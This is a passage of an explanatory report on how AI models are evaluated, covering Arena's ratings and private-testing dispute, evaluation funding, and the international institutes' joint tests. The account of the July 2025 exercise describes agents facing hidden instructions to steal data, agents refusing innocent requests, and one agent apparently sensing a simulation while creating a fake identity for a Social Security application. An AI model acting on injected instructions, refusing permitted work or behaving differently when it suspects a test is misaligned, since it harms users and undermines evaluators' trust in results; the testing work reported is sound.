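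The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropies set up in 2023, has produced more concrete results. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. It used developers' money to support the Virology Capabilities Test, which an outside biosecurity group, SecureBio, designed. The test uses 322 questions, some with original laboratory photographs, to assess whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Anthropic has used it on a major release, Claude Opus 4, and included it in that model's safety report.

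### Enforcement and upkeep

A coalition can enforce its rules only if it controls something that members want. MLPerf can remove a company that breaks its rules from results that customers read. EvalEval can put a warning next to an incomplete record, but the developer loses little by ignoring it. The Frontier Model Forum could in principle insist on its entry criteria, but the board that would have to discipline a company consists of that company and its peers.

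Coalitions also have to pay for upkeep, which Inspect Evals struggled to do, and the organisations that manage their funding can close. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over the fund. Participants in AILuminate's working group have at least made upkeep easier to assess. According to MLCommons, they worked with the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, on a "Benchmarks' Benchmark" that rates how reliably other people run their benchmarks.

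Some developers now seem to want a body with more authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the three companies plan to set up this separate body by early 2027. The authority would set standards for pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The three companies already belong to the Forum, so the plan suggests that they don't expect the Forum to do these things.

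The new body might still have the Forum's main weakness. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that companies that could benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write them. The plan for the new body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine and expel brokers because federal law backs it and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Nobody has yet explained what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules.

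## What do leaderboards, careers and funding reward?

Developers can ignore most coalitions with little consequence, but a popular leaderboard is harder to ignore. Buyers can't easily judge a model's abilities, so they rely on scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high score can lead customers to adopt the model, journalists to write about it, and investors to give its developer more money, some of which pays for work on the next score.

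When nobody cares about a test, a high score mostly reflects ability. Once these rewards make the score worth money, it also reflects how much effort the developer put into that particular test, even if nobody cheats. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena says it counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. Visitors ask whatever they like, so models have no fixed list of answers to memorise.

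Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, so that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead just over 52%. The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would usually beat C.

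### From research project to company

Arena first relied on donations and grants from sources such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Google's data-science platform Kaggle, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. When its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, LMArena said, "We haven't fully worked out the business model", but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. That September, LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Customers get detailed analysis of how people voted, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates.

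The company then grew very quickly:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | none from AI Evaluations yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

The latest figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The first valuation is inferred from SiliconANGLE's report that Arena's valuation had tripled by January. Annualised revenue scales up a short period's sales to a full year. Arena's could fall quickly because customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

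Arena's customers include the developers it ranks. When it launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of Arena's commercial interests. There is no public evidence that a customer can buy a higher rating, but customers can buy information about what voters like, which helps them earn one. Arena profits from selling this information, even though everyone else needs developers not to tune their models too closely to its voters' preferences.

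Arena now wants a larger role. When it announced its October funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It also launched an alignment leaderboard, which checks whether models take unrequested actions, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version. An organisation that does this work will sometimes have to publish unfavourable results about its own customers.

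### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether Arena's practices favoured some developers. It combined records of two million votes with data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. The researchers disclosed this and said they became suspicious when a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

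Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names and see the results before they choose which version to release. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such entries from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from universities. Arena published a rating only for the version a company released, so readers couldn't tell whether it was the company's only attempt or the best of many.

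Meta's first Llama 4 entry on Arena was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena later had to add the version that the public could download. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the first version was customised.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a second attempt could help by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

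### How the best of *N* equal models gets a better score

The scores of the two identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point difference between them. A developer that can pick its best result therefore tends to report a score that is too high by chance.

Suppose a developer has *N* equally good versions of a model, all with a true rating of 1200. If each faces opponents of similar strength and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n*. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, which is the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 points after 3,000. The expected rating of the best-scoring version is

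1200 + *e*(*N*) × standard error,

where *e*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Versions tested | *e*(*N*) | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

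The versions are equally good, so the whole gain is luck. A 22-point rise would increase a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 53%, but it could move the model up several places where ratings are close together.

Arena replied to the paper with its own simulation, which gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the figure in the table. Singh and colleagues had given much larger gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both follow from the same assumptions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary. The objection is sound, since a gain of 100 points from ten versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

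Arena also argued that new votes remove the bias. If the winning version gained 22 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, the expected gain falls to about 7 points. This is also right, but a company probably gets most of its publicity on launch day, before many new votes arrive.

The harder disagreement is over versions that really differ. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 1,000 votes, the leading version will score about 46 points above the average. About 11 of these points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in, but the other 35 will remain because Arena's voters do prefer that version.

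Arena considers the lasting part of the gain legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if its voters want the same things as other users. But a developer with 27 attempts can choose the version that Arena's voters like best, which a developer with one attempt cannot do. Willison was disappointed that Arena's response did not address this incentive to enter many versions and publish only the best.

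Best-of-*N* selection is clearer evidence than most benchmark faults that incentives hold evaluation back. Picking the best result can only raise a score, whereas a broken test or a wrong setting can raise or lower it.

### Who gets the data, and what Arena changed

Private tests also give developers the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some of this data helps developers predict later requests, since 7.3% of December 2024 requests appeared again word for word in January.

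To test whether Arena data was useful for training, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of that data they used. They then compared each copy's answers with a Llama model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors. The Cohere model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data. The training made the model better at Arena-style requests but not more knowledgeable, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

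Arena replied that the experiment couldn't show how much a rating on Arena itself would rise, because a language model, not people, had judged these answers. That limits what the experiment shows, but doesn't explain why the model improved on one test and not on the other.

Another dispute is mostly about the definition of an open model. Arena objected to the claim that open models made up only about 9% of its data and put the share at 40.9%. The 9% figure covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights. With open-weight models included, the researchers' figure is 38.6%, close to Arena's.

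Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' requests change over time, so a model that left early keeps a rating based on an older mix of requests. The share of non-English requests, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

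Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena publishes a list of retired models. If it tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. An earlier version of the LMArena policy did this only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the score.

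But Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model, gives them the results privately and shares the conversations with them. It has not adopted the two proposals by Singh and colleagues that would restrict developers most, which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

### A simulated market with secret tests

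Keeping a test's questions secret seems an obvious way to prevent developers from tuning their models to it. Dave and colleagues studied how well this might work in a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In one set of runs, language models made decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, such as how much to spend on safety. Consumers and the media followed fixed rules. Each run lasted 40 simulated months.

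Every AI model in the simulation has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus noise. A consumer's satisfaction is also a weighted sum of the abilities, with weights that reflect what that consumer needs. Developers don't know a benchmark's exact weights, but they learn about the weights from their scores and invest accordingly. Because the 13 benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, developers who follow the scores neglect other abilities that consumers want.

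Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matched best. When the evaluator made all 13 benchmarks secret, the gap narrowed on ten of them. It widened on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap widened because the secret tests in the simulation weighted the abilities slightly differently from the public ones. For example, if a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning, a public medical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives it a score of 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. A secret version that weights the two abilities equally gives it 0.65, though the model is no better at medicine and its users are no more satisfied. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the secrecy, each benchmark's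 gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. The risk therefore comes from testing a different mix of abilities in secret, not from secrecy itself.

This result is a hypothesis about real markets, because the researchers wrote the rules that produced it. They chose the six abilities, the weights and the consumers' needs, and some of these choices affected the outcome. With a different set of starting benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs where simple rules replaced the language models. Counting only consumers who care most about safety reversed the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. In a small extra experiment, charging for submissions increased or decreased market concentration depending on whether language models or simple rules made the decisions.

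Dave and colleagues couldn't check their simulation against a real counterpart, because nobody can observe an AI model's true abilities or run the real market twice. But the simulation suggests a check that evaluators with a public and a secret version of a test could do. They could run the same models on both and see whether models with a particular strength, such as reasoning, gain on the secret one.

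### Why upkeep and replication earn little credit

Academic careers depend heavily on publishing new findings that other researchers cite. The creator of a popular benchmark gets a paper, and then a citation whenever another team uses the benchmark. Someone who spends a year repairing the benchmark's tasks and replacing leaked questions often gets neither, because users continue to cite the original paper. This helps explain why HELM now depends on volunteers and why Inspect Evals had to ask donors for maintenance money, even though both projects had many users.

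Replication also earns little credit. Repeating an agent evaluation can cost thousands of dollars, and journals are least interested in a replication that confirms the original score, even though that is the most useful result for a buyer. The lack of credit is probably one reason why so few published scores can be compared with a second party's result. Cost and lack of access to models must also be reasons.

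Negative results, such as finding no difference between two models, are also hard to publish. If 20 teams compare two equally good models using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, on average one team will find a difference by chance. If only that team publishes, readers see its positive result but not the 19 negative ones. A developer that publishes only the best of its private Arena scores creates the same kind of bias.

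Criticizing a benchmark or leaderboard can still earn researchers credit when the target is well known. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, and Buchanan and colleagues wrote a paper about their repairs to Terminal-Bench. But a researcher gets more attention for exposing a dramatic fault than for the routine work that would have prevented it.

### Tests as a public good

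Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and the supplier can't stop anyone from using it. A published benchmark fits this description well, so Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to invest too little in good tests.

An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by selling some information instead of publishing it all. Arena gives away its ranking and charges for detailed analysis. This works for information that developers can use to improve their products, but it does little to support tests that mainly benefit outsiders. Few customers would pay to learn about a model's environmental impact or the conditions of the people who labelled its data, and these are among the subjects that developers' reports cover worst.

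Esposito and Zhang argue that good tests also become more expensive as models improve. Their model measures a benchmark's validity, *B*, by how well its questions tell the best models apart:

*B* = Σ *ωⱼ* · *φ*(*θⱼ* − *c*) · (1 − *zⱼ*).

Here *θⱼ* is the difficulty of question *j*, *c* is the ability of the best models, *zⱼ* is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it, and *ωⱼ* is its weight. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability match, because a question that all the leading models can answer, or that none can, doesn't distinguish between them. If the leading models all solve the same 90 questions on a 100-question test, any difference between their scores comes from the other ten. As *c* rises, the test's builders have to keep replacing questions with harder ones.

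Few people can write those harder questions. According to Esposito and Zhang, the writers need deep knowledge of a field, judgment they can't reduce to rules, an understanding of how AI models fail, and skill in designing tests. They call this group "the evaluative 1%" and argue that hiring thousands of less expert people would mostly add easy questions. The cost of a useful question therefore rises faster and faster as models improve.

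The evidence on pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Among more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, the average worker earned about 15–25% more per hour than in their main job. Workers in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35–50% more. After adjusting for profession, credentials and experience, the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter.

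These figures show that AI companies pay extra for difficult expert work, but not how much a good benchmark question costs or how quickly the cost is rising. The data cover training work as well as evaluation, and they come from a company that profits from demand for scarce experts. A 50% premium looks affordable for large AI developers, though it may be a serious obstacle for a university group. The argument is weakest in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check an answer that no expert has worked out in advance.

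Esposito and Zhang recommend that evaluators keep current test questions secret but publish how they choose their experts, check for leaks and retire old questions. They also want governments to fund tests as they fund other scientific measurement, through institutes independent of AI developers.

### Who pays for evaluation now

Money for evaluation comes from several kinds of funder, and the amounts differ enormously:

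| Who pays | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Arena's paid evaluations | over $100 million in annualised revenue |
| Investors | Arena's three funding rounds, 2025–2026 | $450 million |
| Developers and philanthropies | The AI Safety Fund's first two rounds | over $9.2 million |
| Individual donors | Maintenance of Inspect Evals | $50,000 |
| A government | UK AISI's support for Inspect Evals | 1.2 of the three posts requested |

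These are examples, not totals for each kind of funder. UK AISI, for instance, spends far more on its own testing than on this library. Still, at its current rate, Arena takes in $50,000 about every four and a half hours. Many people use what each organisation provides, but particular customers need Arena's product for their next release, while the library's benefits are spread across everyone who runs its tests.

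Academic projects often combine several funding sources. Dave and colleagues acknowledge support from American government agencies, philanthropies including the MacArthur Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and Stanford University, and one of the lead researchers has a fellowship from Microsoft. Having several funders makes a project less dependent on any one of them, but most grants end after a few years, and a benchmark needs repairs for as long as people use it.

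Customers can provide steadier income than grants, but the customers with the most money are often the developers whose systems are being evaluated. An evaluator that relies on them has a reason to avoid results that would lose it the next contract, even if nobody asks it to change a score. Under some proposals, developers would therefore pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluator.

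## What do government institutes and their joint tests contribute?

Governments can pay for AI evaluation out of taxes, so a state institute doesn't need contracts from the developers whose models it tests. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to test new systems and develop technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Funding on this scale lets an institute keep the same team across model releases, which is hard to do with volunteers and short grants.

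State bodies can also work with material too dangerous to publish. A realistic test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons may contain instructions for making them. Governments can give staff security clearance and let them consult intelligence officers and weapons scientists. The Canadian institute's guidance for the AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators could share with government institutes methods of defeating a model's safeguards, and that these institutes are well suited to keeping test questions secret.

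Another advantage of government institutes is early access to models. UK AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Companies grant this access by agreement and can refuse it. Those that grant it get free expert testing and good relations with a government that may later regulate them.

### The British and American institutes in late 2026

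The American counterpart of UK AISI started as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI and UK AISI have similar tasks but very different prospects.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research what advanced AI can do, and develop and test ways to reduce its risks | Assess the safety of new AI systems and support standards |
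| Place in government | Part of the science and technology ministry | Division of the Commerce Department |
| Size and money | £120 million added in October 2026 | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press; a bill to authorise its funding was in Congress in June 2026 |
| Leadership | Two directors | No permanent leader in November 2026 |
| Access | Tests leading models before release, by agreement | Signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 |
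| Published work | Inspect, the Engineering Playbook, studies of cyberattack skills and persuasion | Code for cyber tests, guidance on agents that cheat, a template for evaluation reports |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies some questions that no single developer has much reason to study. For example, it compared open-weight and closed models on cyberattack skills and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the size of this gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will become available to anyone who downloads a model.

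The American centre has been much less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of the standards agency NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). A month earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

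That month, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The government is still working on evaluation guidance, and NIST asked for comments on a new draft the same month. But if only officials see the centre's test results, outside researchers can't check them and buyers can't use them.

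An institute free of commercial pressure can still face political pressure. UK AISI is part of a ministry, though some of its correspondence with the Prime Minister is public. Its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day.

### The international network

In November 2024, institutes and government offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network had refocused on the science of evaluation. The UK is coordinating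 its work in 2026.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Their main purpose was to find out how institutes should test together. The network warned readers not to treat the second exercise's scores as evidence that a model was safe to release.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
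| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, two for each half of the exercise |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, cyberattack skills | Fraud, data leaks and cyberattack skills, all with agents |
| Scoring of harmful behaviour | None | One language model, checked by people | Two language models, checked by people |

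### November 2024: one model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. All three gave the model eight worked examples with written-out reasoning, and two of them used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

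The teams found two causes because they had run the same test and shared their code and logs. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. None of the three institutes had a model to sell, so commercial incentives can't explain the original discrepancy.

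The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, has questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall *R* (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The British team got 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked the model to reason first and gave it detailed instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. Debugging can't remove this gap, because each score correctly measures something slightly different. Readers need to know whether the evaluator wanted to measure the model's typical performance or its best.

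The American institute also ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have caused part of the gap.

### February 2025: a judge that trusted warnings

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the 699 prompts, 400 of them from MLCommons' AILuminate. They covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Institutes translated them into nine languages, sometimes only in part. Singapore's institute ran the two models on its own software, Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language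 did the same.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

The automated judge's verdicts differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean.

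The two models' average scores were 11.4 points apart, so a judge that disagrees with humans on 18.9% of answers could hide a difference of that size or create a false one. A shortage of training data can't fully explain the disagreement, because Japanese has the highest rate and Mandarin's is higher than Farsi's. The network's early summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), emphasised languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

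The judge went wrong most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model said that the hair would need its root and proper storage, and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because so much practical detail seemed to encourage the test.

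Human annotators had difficulties too, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Local law also affected whether a prompt was harmful. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright, involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that this doesn't violate copyright in Canada, where protection expired in 2016.

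In a separate part of the exercise, led by the UK, the institutes tested Mistral Large on two sets of cyber tasks. This time they agreed on their prompts before starting, so they had much less work to do reconciling results afterwards.

### July 2025: agents and less reliable judges

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots, and its scoring problems were worse. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the part on fraud and data leaks had 156 tasks in each language. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to steal data while doing the work. A third type was innocent but vague or risky, such as a request to post a list of messages when one contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money was at risk.

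The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent failed if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused an innocent request or couldn't operate the tools. These last two problems affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence. Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each type of task, which would help to distinguish the two.

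Two language models judged the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human reviewers passed about 35% of attempts overall, so a judge that failed every attempt without reading it would disagree with them about 35% of the time. The comparison is rough because pass rates varied between languages, but in the worst cases the automated judges seem to have been of little use.

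The judges were usually too lenient. One treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already started, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. UK AISI concluded that evaluators should examine an agent's steps as well as the outcome.

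A few agents also seemed to notice that the situation was artificial. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then remarked that people should use "such simulations responsibly". It might have refused if it had believed the application was real, but the test can't show whether it would have.

In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the budget barely helped. A year later, UK AISI warned that low token budgets can lead evaluators to underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks. Evaluators need to repeat this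 check because a budget that is large enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next.

On about half the tasks in the easier benchmark, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Repeating the tasks reduced the uncertainty in the average score over the first five attempts but had little further effect after that.

### The 2026 guidance

The network has published no joint test since then, but in July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automated scoring. The document does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, which had caused much of the trouble in the joint exercises. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members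 plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

Several recommendations address problems found in the exercises. Evaluators should compare an automated judge with human judges on a representative sample, and keep the judge's logs along with those of the model under test. They should score every model by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts to find the best each model can do. They should also record which company hosted the model, because two hosts can run the same model with different settings and get different results.

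The network's most specific advice is to adjust prompts on different questions from those in the final test, as METR does with its scaffolds. It suggests using two to five questions for a first look and 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

Keeping so few questions for the end makes the final score less precise. On a 300-question benchmark, an evaluator who kept 25% would base the final score on 75 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 75), or 5.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for all 300 questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more than the share.

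It also seems mistaken to advise evaluators to detect a badly hosted model by checking that its results on the first-look questions are broadly consistent with published scores. With five questions, a single answer changes the score by 20 points, so only a very serious fault would show. Using the developer's published score as the reference is also risky, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when the two scores differ will miss errors that make them agree.

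In February 2026, the network had listed five questions on which its members and industry had not reached agreement:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how harm could occur
- what evaluators with little money should do first
- what they should publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it

Members have since published posts on these subjects. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a result will inform and what result would change it, and then to begin with light tests. Singapore's institute wants tests of complete systems to use realistic environments and to measure how a system reached its result. Canada's institute favours openness by default, but would keep a large part of each test secret to prevent contamination. There is still disagreement about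 how large that part should be and whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

### Who controls the shared work

Agreement on methods doesn't give every member the same control over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what evaluators test and how they score it. It includes setting the rules of the whole evaluation, which gives a member more authority than contributing tasks under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that an evaluation needs.

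Adan and colleagues coded each member's part in each exercise, which gave 29 records. The totals show a clear division of labour:

| Recorded role | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led all three exercises and ran models in each | Singapore, UK |
| Led one exercise and ran models in that one | Japan, US |
| Never led, but ran models | Australia (in two exercises); the EU AI Office, France and South Korea (in one each) |
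| Never led, and no recorded model runs | Canada, Kenya |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Among the others, Australia and France designed new parts in two exercises, and South Korea and Kenya did so in one. Kenya, the only African member, reviewed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks, with their tools, for the third. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and led the analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either, so national income alone doesn't explain who runs the tests.

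The same study examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's part in the last two joint exercises. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, African teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure. In the other three, they controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure but had few resources.

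Only two projects reached what the researchers call high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on powerful processors that a foundation grant paid for. A South African team studied the sentiment of social media posts with university computers, rented cloud services and volunteers. Teams that had only design authority reached partial independence at most. Several of these teams relied on free computing or model credits from companies, and that support can end.

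Expensive hardware is not always the obstacle. In a study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona did all the computing on a single ordinary graphics card. The African sites had no role in the design and analysis, and more computing power alone would not have given them one.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition. They define independence to include the ability to run and repeat a test, which requires infrastructure. They also code a grant as the evaluator's own resource, but a company's free credits as only partly so. That is reasonable because a company can withdraw credits from a critic, though grants also run out.

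The evidence comes from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. They can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or preferred to specialise. Twelve projects are too few for statistical conclusions, and two had not run any models. In the second exercise, Kenya may have been less dependent than the coding suggests. The test data are public and both models had open weights, so repeating the exercise would have required staff and computers but not Singapore's permission.

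Letting one institute run everything on a common platform also has an advantage, because the first exercise showed how easily separate teams get different scores. But it removes the second set of results that exposed those differences. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia each reran the tests in one language, which provided a partial check. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. If a different member also reran part of each exercise on its own equipment, that member would gain experience, and the network would be more likely to catch errors in the leader's code.

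## What does an outside evaluator need in order to be independent?

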